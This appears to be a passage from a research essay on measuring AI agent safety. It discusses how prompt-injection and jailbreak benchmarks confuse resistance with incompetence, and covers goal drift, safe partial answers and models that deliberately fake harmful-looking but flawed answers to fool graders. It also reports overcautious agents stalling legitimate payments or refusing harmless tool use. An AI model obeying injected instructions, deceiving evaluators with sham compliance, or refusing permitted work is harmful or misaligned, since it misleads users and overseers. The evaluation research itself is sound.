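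Loyalty to the old goal explains less when someone rewrites the system prompt before the agent starts, because the agent never sees that goal. If the rewrite comes partway through a run, the agent's context still contains its work on the old goal, which may lead it to keep pursuing that goal.

### What to count

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a prompt injection benchmark that several later studies reuse. It combines 97 user tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Programs check the final state of the software, for example whether the agent sent a particular email.

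The researchers measured how many user tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and how often it completes the attacker's goal. Performance without an attack indicates the agent's general ability. Performance on the user's tasks under attack helps distinguish an agent that ignored the attack from one that the attack derailed, since a derailed agent may complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal.

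Later benchmarks also count attempts at the attacker's goal. If every completed attack begins with an attempt, then:

attack success rate = attempt rate × share of attempts completed

Suppose agents C and D both complete 80% of their users' tasks when nobody attacks them. In 100 runs with an injection, C attempts the attacker's goal 90 times and completes it 9 times, while D attempts it 10 times and also completes it 9 times. Both have an attack success rate of 9%, but C's is low because it failed at most of its attempts, and D's is low because it made few. If later versions attempted the attacker's goal equally often but completed 90% of their attempts, C's attack success rate would rise to 81% and D's would stay at 9%.

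How often D completed the user's task is further evidence. If it did so in 75 of the 100 runs, it mostly carried on with its work, but if it did so in only 10, something else usually stopped it. An agent can also do both tasks, as *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) notes, by carrying out the attacker's instruction and then returning to the user's. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues define success under attack as completing the user's task without any harmful side effects.

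### Agents that start the attacker's task but don't finish it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. It combined 21 attacker goals with two simple user tasks per site and two types of injection, making 84 cases. A language model judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

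| Agent | Diverted by the attack | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, web text given low priority | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| o1, web text given low priority | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Evtimov and colleagues use the term "security through incompetence" for the gap between how often an injection diverts an agent and how often the agent completes the attacker's goal. They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one set of 21 attacks. In nearly half, its first action after encountering the injection advanced the attacker's goal. After that it often became confused and took irrelevant actions, even when its written reasoning was still directed at that goal.

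The two rows for GPT-4o mini show how misleading completions can be. In the second setup, the agent received web pages in a type of message that its developer had trained it to trust less than the user's instructions. If you looked only at completed attacks, this defence would seem perfect. But the attacks diverted the agent more often than before, and it completed fewer than a third of the user's tasks. (The setups also differed in how the agent called its tools and how much it remembered, so the defence may not be to blame for all of this.)

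An injection can divert an agent without making it willing to do harm. In one run, an agent opened the account settings as the injection had told it to, then went back to looking for the user's task without changing anything. The researchers present this as a partial success for the attacker. An agent may also mistake the injected instruction for part of the user's task, in which case it is still trying to do what the user wants.

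Some of the agents that weren't diverted may never have read the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can complete one of WASP's user tasks, posting a specified comment on a GitLab issue, without reading the description that contains the attack. If it does so, its failure to follow the attacker doesn't reflect loyalty or an objection to harm.

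WASP also has no exact baseline for ability. Evtimov and colleagues ran the agents on ordinary web tasks without attacks, but those tasks were much harder than WASP's user tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 2% of them. We therefore can't tell how many of Claude's failures on the user tasks came from the attacks. Papers also define a successful attack differently. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion on WASP, which would make GPT-4o's rate 32.1% instead of 1.2%.

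### Starting the test at the injection

Computer-use agents operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, and weaker ones often have trouble navigating. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o often failed to reach the page that contained the injection, so in their main test they opened that page before the agent started. The test has 864 cases, which combine nine ordinary goals, such as installing software, with 24 harmful ones. The researchers ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if any run succeeded.

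GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of the cases and completed it in 66.2%. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet built for computer use attempted more attacks than the general-purpose version (74.4% compared with 64.3%) but completed fewer (31.2% compared with 41.4%), so it looks safer if only completed attacks are counted.

The gap between attempts and completions was widest for goals that involved stealing files, which take many steps. On two of the three web platforms, attempt rates for these goals ranged from 8% to 88%, but no agent completed any. On the third, a chat service where sending a file is easier, GPT-4o attempted every theft and completed 30% of them.

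An agent may leave an attempt incomplete because it recognised the harm and stopped, rather than because it lacked the ability to finish. To find out why attacks failed, Liao and colleagues had several agents do 50 tasks from the beginning, including the search for the right page, and sorted the outcomes by hand. The attack success rate in these runs therefore also depends on how often the agent reaches the injection. The table regroups their counts for four Claude computer-use agents, treating runs in which the agent ignored or detected the injection as no attempt.

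| Agent | Reached the injection | Attempted the attack after reaching it | Completed the attack after attempting it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

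Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate, but the attacks on them failed for almost opposite reasons. In 22 of the 25 failed attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model either never found the injection or couldn't complete the attacker's task. Opus 4.6 always found the injection and completed the attacker's task every time it tried. In all 25 failed attacks on Opus 4.6, it recognised the injection as an attack and kept to the user's task.

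A low success rate may also come from safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's computer-use agent, Operator, asks the user for confirmation before critical actions and when it detects an injection. In the main test, it completed 7.6% of attacks when the researchers assumed the user would intervene at these points, and 30.9% when they assumed an inattentive user would approve everything.

### Do more capable agents score as less safe?

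The attack success rate rose from 50% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% with the newer Opus 4.5, although both attempted about nine in ten of the attacks they reached. Opus 4.5 did more harm because it was better at finding pages and finishing tasks. Liao and colleagues chose the 50 cases that had worked best in the main test, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Opus 4.5. That choice would tend to inflate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, so it can't explain the rise.

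AgentDojo's 2024 results had already suggested the same pattern. Across its ten models, the rank correlation between performance without an attack and attack success rate is 0.79, calculated from the paper's figures. Here are five of the ten models.

| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
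| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |

Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection gets them to try it. Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, but it failed at three quarters of its ordinary tasks, so its low rate is poor evidence of resistance.

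Claude 3 Opus is the main exception. Without an attack, it was nearly as capable as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often, so a lack of general ability can't explain the difference. Among the other nine models, the rank correlation is 0.97. More capable agents therefore score as less safe when their resistance stays about the same, but resistance can change. For example, Opus 4.6 was at least as capable as Opus 4.5 on these tasks and did less harm because it attempted fewer attacks.

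*BrowseSafe++* (2026) also found large differences in resistance. It tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker that could revise each injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks for any agent. With revision, the success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Revision also reversed the order of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, whose rates under the fixed injections were 2.1% and 0.5%. The agents were evidently able to complete many of the same goals, so the low rates under the fixed injections mostly reflected weak attacks.

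Some of the attack goals in *BrowseSafe++* only require the agent to give a particular answer, while others require it to change something in an application. Revised attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 40.6% of tasks with answer goals and 7.9% of tasks with application goals. Inability is unlikely to explain the lower rate, because the other five agents reached 59% to 91% on application goals. Counting how often Sonnet 5 attempted the changes would show whether it tried and failed.

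Attack success rates also depend heavily on which attacks the tester includes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that counted every attack its participants tried, and 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Attacks on the same model succeeded 83% of the time in RedTeamCUA, where Liao and colleagues used 50 cases that had already worked on other agents.

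### Failed attacks without resistance

An attack can fail because the agent is reluctant to do anything. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo under its default system prompt. The researchers read its transcripts and found that it had often put off financial actions because the instructions left out details. An agent that hesitates over every payment would also hesitate over a legitimate one, so the zero success rate isn't good evidence of how it responds to attackers. The researchers then changed the system prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification.

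Training an agent to resist injections can make this problem worse. *The Autonomy Tax* (March 2026) reports that models trained with two published defences failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original models. The agents hadn't yet read any outside text, so these failures couldn't be a response to an attack. One defence mostly led to invalid commands, and the other often made the models refuse to use their tools.

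Scoring rules can hide such failures. *Heads of Security* (2026) counts a run that exceeds its limits as a failure of both the user's task and the attacker's. An agent stuck in a loop therefore lowers the attack success rate, and the problem is visible only in the user's failed task.

An attack that fails by the benchmark's rules can still do harm. AgentDojo's check requires the agent to meet the exact goal, so a transfer of the user's money to the wrong account counts as a failed attack. One of its injected goals is to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, but it often did one. *AgentArmor* (2025) grades separately whether the agent ignored the attack, half completed it, carried it out with wrong details or completed it. Incompetence can also cause harm without an attacker. *CONTRA* (2026) tested agents under different configurations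 and found that some sent messages to the wrong person or deleted files in bulk after misreading an unclear instruction.

### Rewritten goals and goal drift

Injection benchmarks mostly use harmful goals, but Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied agents whose goal competes with another that isn't plainly harmful. The agents managed a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt set one of two goals, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch to it.

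The researchers measured the share of its budget that an agent invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal. They compared this with a baseline run without pressure:

goal drift = share in the baseline run − share under pressure

An agent that invested 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure would have a drift of 0.2. If the share rose under pressure, the drift counted as zero.

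With a system prompt that only stated the goal, drift away from profit ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and drift away from low emissions ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The models may have preferred low emissions because of their training, but the researchers caution that the texts arguing for each goal also differed. Adding a few sentences to insist on the assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every case. Firmer instructions can therefore make an agent appear more loyal to its goal.

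A second experiment came closer to rewriting the goal. The system prompt told the agents to pursue profit for a while and then return to their main goal of reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs. The other models tended to drift further the longer they had pursued profit. They were also more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones.

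In this part of the study, the researchers checked that each agent was able to pursue the temporary goal by making sure it had put more than 95% of its portfolio into profitable stocks before the switch. At the end of some runs, they also asked the agents to state their goal. GPT-4o mini stated something close to the competing goal in a large majority of these runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This suggests that GPT-4o mini had lost track of its goal and wasn't just trading badly.

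Lost ability can still raise the drift score even when the agent's goal has not changed. An agent that stopped using its tools would invest nothing and get the highest possible drift, so it would look less faithful in this study. In an injection benchmark, the same inability would make it look safer. The baseline run shows whether the agent could trade under normal conditions, but not whether a long or confusing run later damaged that ability.

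In one experiment, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier messages and tool calls with random text, and drift increased as they added more of it. They suggest that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier messages, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copied random text couldn't call its tools, so it would get a high drift score without having adopted the other goal.

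An agent can also seem loyal to its original goal because it is copying a pattern. When the assigned goal stayed the same throughout a run, the agents could stick to it by repeating what they had done before. They had more difficulty returning to a goal when that required them to change their behaviour. An agent that ignores a goal rewritten partway through a run might therefore just be repeating its earlier behaviour, without objecting to the new goal or valuing the old one.

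### A harmless goal in the same place

AgentDojo, WASP and RedTeamCUA don't pair each harmful injected goal with a matched harmless one in the same email or web page. Arike and colleagues used goals that weren't plainly harmful, but didn't compare them with a harmful replacement. Each kind of study therefore has only half of the comparison that would show whether an agent that doesn't pursue a harmful goal objects to the harm, is loyal to its original goal, or is unable to do the task.

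The missing comparison with harmless goals would help to interpret one of AgentDojo's results. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeed when the goal is unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone an authentication code. The models may have objected to sharing a secret, but the injected goals also range from one step to twenty, so difficulty could explain some of the difference. A harmless version would have the agent email an equally long but unimportant number from the same inbox. If the agent sent the number but not the code, an objection to harm would be the best explanation. If it ignored both, loyalty to the user's original task would be more likely. If it tried to send both and failed, it probably lacked the ability.

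If an agent ignores both versions, we can't tell whether it could have done the task, and a well-trained agent should usually ignore a stranger's instructions even when they are harmless. AgentDojo partly solves this problem. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the benchmark can also give the attacker's task to the agent as an ordinary request from the user. The agent then has no other task to stay loyal to, and a success shows that it can do the attacker's task under good conditions, though not that it could still do so if it came across the task partway through other work.

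A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes third-party instructions that help with the user's task, according to *StepGuard* (2026). An agent has good reason to follow these, so its performance on them could show whether it can still act on instructions in outside text. The helpful instructions would need to match the harmful ones in length and difficulty to serve as a benign control.

The control is simpler for a rewritten system prompt, because an agent should normally accept a harmless new goal from whoever deploys it. An evaluator could replace the original goal with a harmful one in some runs and an equally demanding harmless one in others, leaving the rest of the instructions unchanged. As with a jailbreak, poor work on only the harmful goal would suggest that the agent's values survived, while poor work on both would suggest that it lost ability.

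## Answers that comply in form but not in substance

A harm score doesn't show why an agent that accepted a harmful request did it badly. To find out, someone has to read what the agent wrote and did. In AgentHarm's task of ordering a fake passport, an agent with damaged ability might write a suitable email but send it to an address it made up. Another agent might openly do only part of the job, for example by giving a general account of passport fraud that leaves out anything the user could act on. A third might email the forger without asking for a passport, then tell the user it has placed the order. None of the three refuses, but the first scores low because its ability is damaged, while the other two score low because their trained values still affect what they do.

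### What the AgentHarm logs show

Andriushchenko and colleagues read logs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to find out why more capable models scored higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo's most common mistake was probably inventing parameters, the details that an agent passes to a tool, such as a file name. Most of the benchmark's tools let an agent correct this, for instance by returning a message that the file doesn't exist, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse at recovering. It also often called several tools at once when one of them depended on another's result. When a task involved messaging several people from a database, it sometimes called the messaging tool only once.

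GPT-4o was better at calling tools in the right order, but its refusal training interfered more with its work. In one case, it wrote a tweet discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it. In others, it made a first tool call and then wrote a respectful message instead of the abusive one the user wanted.

Both kinds of failure lower the harm score. GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors look like ordinary weakness, since it scored about the same on the public tasks with and without the jailbreak. GPT-4o could write a tweet, so the changed message is better explained by surviving values. The researchers describe examples but give no counts. Still, softened messages can't have lowered GPT-4o's harm score much on average, because its non-refusal score under the jailbreak was still high.

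The total score can hide the difference. In the passport task, an agent fails one of the four conditions if it emails the wrong address, or if it emails the right address but doesn't ask for a passport. If the conditions count equally, it scores 0.75 either way. Reporting each condition separately would distinguish the two cases, although an agent could also get the address wrong on purpose.

### Safe partial answers

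Some developers now train models to give partial help. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer according to its helpfulness *h* and its safety *s*, both between 0 and 1:

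reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose a fully harmful answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might have a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety of 1, which gives a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal well or suggesting a lawful alternative.

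To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They also compared GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions, with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. In both comparisons, the model trained to give safe completions had less severe unsafe answers. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is the more capable model, so a lack of ability can't explain why its unsafe answers were less harmful. The study wasn't designed to measure jailbreaks, so the pattern might not hold under a strong one.

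This kind of training can make a model look damaged when its ability is unchanged. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and scores 0.80 on the other 30. Its harm score is 0.24 and its non-refusal score is 0.80. After retraining, it gives safe partial answers to the 70 requests it used to refuse, and the grader scores each one 0.10 for containing something relevant. The harm score rises to 0.31, the refusal rate falls to zero, and the non-refusal score falls from 0.80 to 0.31. Someone who used the non-refusal score to measure ability would conclude that the model had lost more than 60% of its ability.

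Whether a safe completion enters the non-refusal score depends on what the grader counts as a refusal. The StrongREJECT rubric treats an answer with no useful specifics as a refusal, so it would exclude many safe completions that a grader looking only for explicit refusals would include. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals, so the problem is likely to grow.

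### Deliberately false answers

A model can also withhold help without openly refusing. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by writing an answer that only looked harmful. Each model first reasoned about the options, then picked one and wrote the matching answer. Because the response includes the model's choice, researchers can distinguish a deliberately bad answer from the best the model could do.

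Many models faked an answer instead of refusing, but the researchers couldn't find out why. Among Google's Gemini models, newer and larger ones faked more often. Grok 3 was mostly honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked. Across 41 models, the correlation between faking and general capability was weak enough to be due to chance (r = 0.21). Turning reasoning on or off made no significant difference in the Qwen3 models, and a model's tendency to lie on another benchmark didn't predict its faking.

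GPT-5's result fits its training in open partial help, though the study doesn't establish that link.

The experiment measures which option models prefer once someone has suggested faking, not how often they think of it themselves under a jailbreak. On that question, Panfilov and colleagues cite what they call anecdotal evidence from other groups. Testers at OpenAI and Anthropic described models that seemed to comply with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer. Another group found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes chose to pretend to accept a request and then give unhelpful information. So the behaviour does occur without the multiple-choice setup, but these reports don't show how often.

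### When a false answer raises the harm score

A deliberately false answer can get a high harm score, although it should get a low one because it would not help anyone do harm. The StrongREJECT formula gives credit for answers that are specific and convincing, and a good fake is both. In one example, the model QwQ-32B listed chemicals and described how to make them, but two of the chemicals don't exist. A grader that doesn't detect this would treat the answer as a detailed recipe.

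To test automated graders directly, Panfilov and colleagues told each model to write answers that looked harmful but were safe and deliberately flawed. They removed the refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight graders, including StrongREJECT with GPT-5 mini as the underlying model. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every grader. The original version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, was fooled least often, but the researchers attributed this to its known tendency to miss harmful content, which means it flags few answers of any kind, including fakes.

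This test is imperfect because a model told to write a flawed answer may write a correct one anyway, and the grader would then be right to call it harmful. The researchers checked some open models by measuring their internal activity, but couldn't do this for closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful questions with answers based on real criminal knowledge and replaced more and more of the facts with invented ones, while keeping the malicious tone. Once no real facts remained, they graded the answers using 20 combinations of five published grading methods and four models. Thirteen combinations still flagged at least 82% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. One flagged none, but that result alone doesn't show whether it would have caught a real jailbreak.

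A grader can reasonably flag a faked answer if its job is only to detect that a model stopped refusing, but the resulting score doesn't measure harmful help. If a model switches from refusing to faking, its harm score will rise under a grader that rewards convincing detail and stay near zero under one that can recognise the falsehoods, even though the model's values have held in both cases. Answers from a model with damaged ability can also score too high, since an accidental mistake in a fluent answer is no easier to spot than a deliberate one.

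### Graders that ask whether an answer is correct

One remedy is to grade answers on how correct they are instead of how convincing they are. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the StrongREJECT rubric this way and keeps its other two grades. The lowest correctness rating means that someone who followed the answer would almost certainly fail, and the highest means that they would almost certainly succeed.

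The new wording sets the right criterion but doesn't add to the grader's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade models with only 1.7 billion parameters, which probably made many mistakes that GPT-4o could recognise. A frontier model's mistakes would be harder for GPT-4o to find.

One of their results may have this problem. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite harmful answers so that the instructions were plausible but thoroughly wrong, then trained a model on the rewritten answers as a defence. The defence was largely ineffective under attack. The attacks may have recovered genuinely useful answers, or the model may have given subtly wrong ones that GPT-4o rated as correct. Experts could settle which happened by checking a sample of the answers.

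Other researchers give the grader something to compare an answer with. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) uses a reference answer for each request and grades a jailbroken answer on its accuracy and substance. But the references draw on knowledge from language models, so a falsehood that the models share could pass as correct. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 jailbreak papers and found that the lack of request-specific criteria had led to misleading conclusions. AgentHarm's conditions are criteria of this kind. They work well for an email address, which a program can check, but checking a recipe or a technical plan takes someone who knows the field.

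### Invented content from models that never knew the answer

A model may give a false answer simply because it doesn't know the subject, without any sabotage or damage from a jailbreak. Yan and colleagues tested models' knowledge without jailbreaks, using questions drawn from criminal manuals and underground forums. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models recalled 17% to 28% of the expected keywords in open-ended answers. They correctly judged whether statements were true or false 62% to 67% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time.

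The researchers asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time. The models got all three right on 41% to 62% of the questions and at least one right on 82% to 84%, which the researchers take as a sign of considerable latent knowledge. But random guessing among four options would get at least one of three right 58% of the time, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks.

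The models did much better at planning than on knowledge. On harmless tasks built with the same structure as harmful ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the models' plans about 0.85 out of 1 for completeness. A model like this can write a well-organised harmful plan and fill its gaps with invented facts. But the knowledge scores may be somewhat too low, because a good answer can use different keywords and underground manuals themselves contain errors.

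Developers can also create such ignorance on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. On a test of the subject that hid the answer options, the models scored at about chance. But when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A low harm score that comes from missing knowledge may therefore rise once the model can search for the missing facts.

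### Telling sabotage from damage

Mistakes that appear on harmful tasks but not on benign controls suggest sabotage. Panfilov and colleagues made this comparison using the EvilMath and UnicornMath problems from Nikolić and colleagues. They found problems that a model could solve in the harmless wording, gave it the harmful wording with an instruction to sabotage its answers, and treated new errors as deliberate. Some of those errors could still be accidents. Outside maths, a model may also have learned less about crime than about the harmless subject used for comparison, which would produce errors only on the harmful tasks.

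Conversely, a model that sabotages truly harmful requests could look honest on this test. When the researchers trained QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful maths problems, it often treated the EvilMath problems as ordinary maths and solved them correctly.

A helpful-only model gives a more direct comparison. If it answers well under a jailbreak and the ordinary version answers badly, the safety training probably caused the difference. If both do equally badly, sabotage is unlikely. But a difference doesn't prove intent, because a refusal that the jailbreak only partly overcame could also spoil an answer. The two versions may also differ in ability, and few people outside the developer can run both.

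Some models reveal their intentions in the reasoning they write before answering. A written plan to alter a key step is strong evidence of sabotage, while a garbled attempt at decoding, which Zhu and colleagues linked to wrong answers, is evidence of damage. Panfilov and colleagues had GPT-5 read the reasoning and answers of eight models on EvilMath and judge whether each model was being deceptive. They compared GPT-5's judgments with those of a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. They trained the probe on facts that a model presented either honestly or dishonestly. The table gives results for five of the models as F1 scores, which fall below a perfect 100% when a detector misses deliberate errors or raises false alarms.

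| Model | Internal probe | GPT-5 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0% | 96.0% |

Both methods worked well on the strongest models and failed on the smallest. The smallest models may deceive in a way that neither method detects, or most of their new errors may have been accidents. If they were accidents, the methods were right not to flag them, and the low scores come from bad labels.

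Written reasoning is useful only if it matches what the model is doing. These models had a reason to mention deception because they had instructions to deceive, but a model that sabotages without being told to might not write down its plan.

The probe doesn't depend on the model admitting in its text that it is faking, but it could be reacting to harmful subject matter instead of dishonesty. An experiment on Qwen3-32B makes this less likely. Researchers attacked the model with optimised strings, once with a system prompt telling it to fake its answers and once with an ordinary safety prompt. The probe flagged 96% of the seemingly harmful answers under the faking prompt and classified the compliant answers under the safety prompt as honest. Strengthening or weakening the same internal signal in QwQ-32B also changed the share of new wrong answers on EvilMath, which ranged from 5% to 96%.

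Probes, however, need access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. They also stopped giving a useful signal in models whose written reasoning didn't reflect how the models reached their answers, so evaluators can't rely on probes to catch cases they would miss by reading the reasoning.

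## How a four-way comparison separates refusal from lost ability

Anyone who can run a model can compare its scores, while most evaluators can't see its internal activity. The comparison uses a set of harmful tasks and a matching set of harmless tasks that take similar work. An evaluator runs the model on both sets with and without the attack, which can be a jailbreak or a replaced goal, and averages the scores in each of the four conditions.

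| | Without the attack | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | Normal ability | Remaining ability, if the model still accepts harmless work |
| Harmful tasks | How much the model helps when someone simply asks | The harm score that most studies report |

When the attack replaces the agent's goal, then in the runs without the attack, the user assigns the same task in an ordinary request.

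Refusals lower the score on plain harmful requests, so that score doesn't measure ability. A helpful-only model avoids this problem because it doesn't refuse. Its score without the attack shows whether the harmful tasks are as hard as their harmless twins, and its score under the attack shows how much the attack reduces ability on the harmful tasks.

### What earlier studies leave out

| Study | Missing part |
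|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, AgentHarm | Harmless tasks under the jailbreak |
| Tur and colleagues, SafeArena | Harmless tasks under the jailbreak |
| Souly and colleagues, exam questions | Harmless tasks matched to the harmful ones |
| Nikolić and colleagues, pseudo-aligned models | Genuinely harmful tasks, and the unrestricted model under the jailbreaks |
| Zhu and colleagues, science questions | Scores for the quality of harmful help |
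| Debenedetti and colleagues, AgentDojo | Harmless injected goals |
| Wang and colleagues, *Jailbreak Context Lingers* | Separate harmless results with and without the jailbreak text |

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked eleven papers on attacks that transform a request and two benchmarks of excessive refusal. The attack papers measured refusals of transformed harmful requests, and the benchmarks measured refusals of plain harmless ones. Neither group reported how often models refuse transformed harmless requests. AgentHarm and SafeArena already contain harmless tasks, so filling this gap would only take another run.

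### Three agents with the same harm score

This example uses three invented agents, A and B from the first section and a new one, C. Each has a harm score of 0.28 under an attack and scores 0.80 on harmless tasks without the attack. We assume that each would also score 0.80 on the harmful tasks without the attack if it did not refuse them.

| Agent | Harmless, no attack | Harmless, under attack | Harmful, under attack |
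|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

All three fall 0.52 short of what they could do. As before, A's whole shortfall is unwillingness and B's is damage.

C lost 0.24 on the harmless tasks, so a willing but equally damaged agent would score 0.56 on the harmful ones. C scores only 0.28. Damage therefore explains 0.24 of the 0.52 shortfall (46%), and unwillingness explains the other 0.28 (54%).

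Those percentages depend on the method. A logarithmic scale compares ratios instead of differences, and on that scale damage explains ln(0.80/0.56) / ln(0.80/0.28) = 34% of the shortfall and unwillingness 66%. If you use differences, the order of the calculation also changes the percentages. Damage multiplies C's score by 0.7 and unwillingness halves it. If you apply unwillingness first, C drops from 0.80 to 0.40, and damage then lowers it to 0.28, so damage explains only 0.12 of the shortfall, or 23%.

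It's more useful to report what C would score if one of the causes disappeared than to divide the shortfall into percentages. If C stopped withholding help, it would score 0.56. If it regained its full ability but unwillingness still halved its score, it would score 0.40.

The score on plain harmful requests provides a baseline for measuring how far the attack weakened each agent's resistance. Suppose all three agents score 0.08 on these requests, a tenth of what they could do. Under the attack, an agent's harm score divided by its harmless score roughly measures its willingness, which is 35% for A, 100% for B and 50% for C. The attack raised all three harm scores by 0.20, but it ended B's resistance and left most of A's in place.

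Because the estimate of unwillingness comes from scores, it includes open refusals as well as any softened messages and deliberately false answers that the grader marks down. If C openly refused 20% of the harmful tasks, refusals alone would lower its expected score from 0.56 to about 0.45. The further drop to 0.28 would mean either that C held back on tasks it had accepted or that the attack did more damage on the harmful tasks than on their twins.

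### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The calculation resembles difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. They compare the change in a place that adopted the policy with the change in a place that didn't, and assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the policy (the parallel trends assumption). In the four-way comparison, the equivalent assumption is that the attack would lower a willing agent's score by the same amount on harmful and harmless tasks.

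"Equally" could mean by the same number of points or by the same proportion. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) explains that parallel trends may hold for an outcome but not for its logarithm, or the other way round. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, adds that it often isn't obvious which form to assume.

Suppose that the harmful tasks are harder than their harmless twins, and that a willing C would score 0.60 on them without the attack. C's score on the harmless tasks fell by 0.24, or 30%. If the harmful tasks lose the same number of points, a willing C would score 0.36 under the attack. If they lose the same proportion, it would score 0.42. C's unwillingness then lowers its score by 0.08 or 0.14, compared with 0.28 when both sets were equally hard. An evaluator who wrongly assumed equal difficulty would overstate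 this effect by at least a factor of two.

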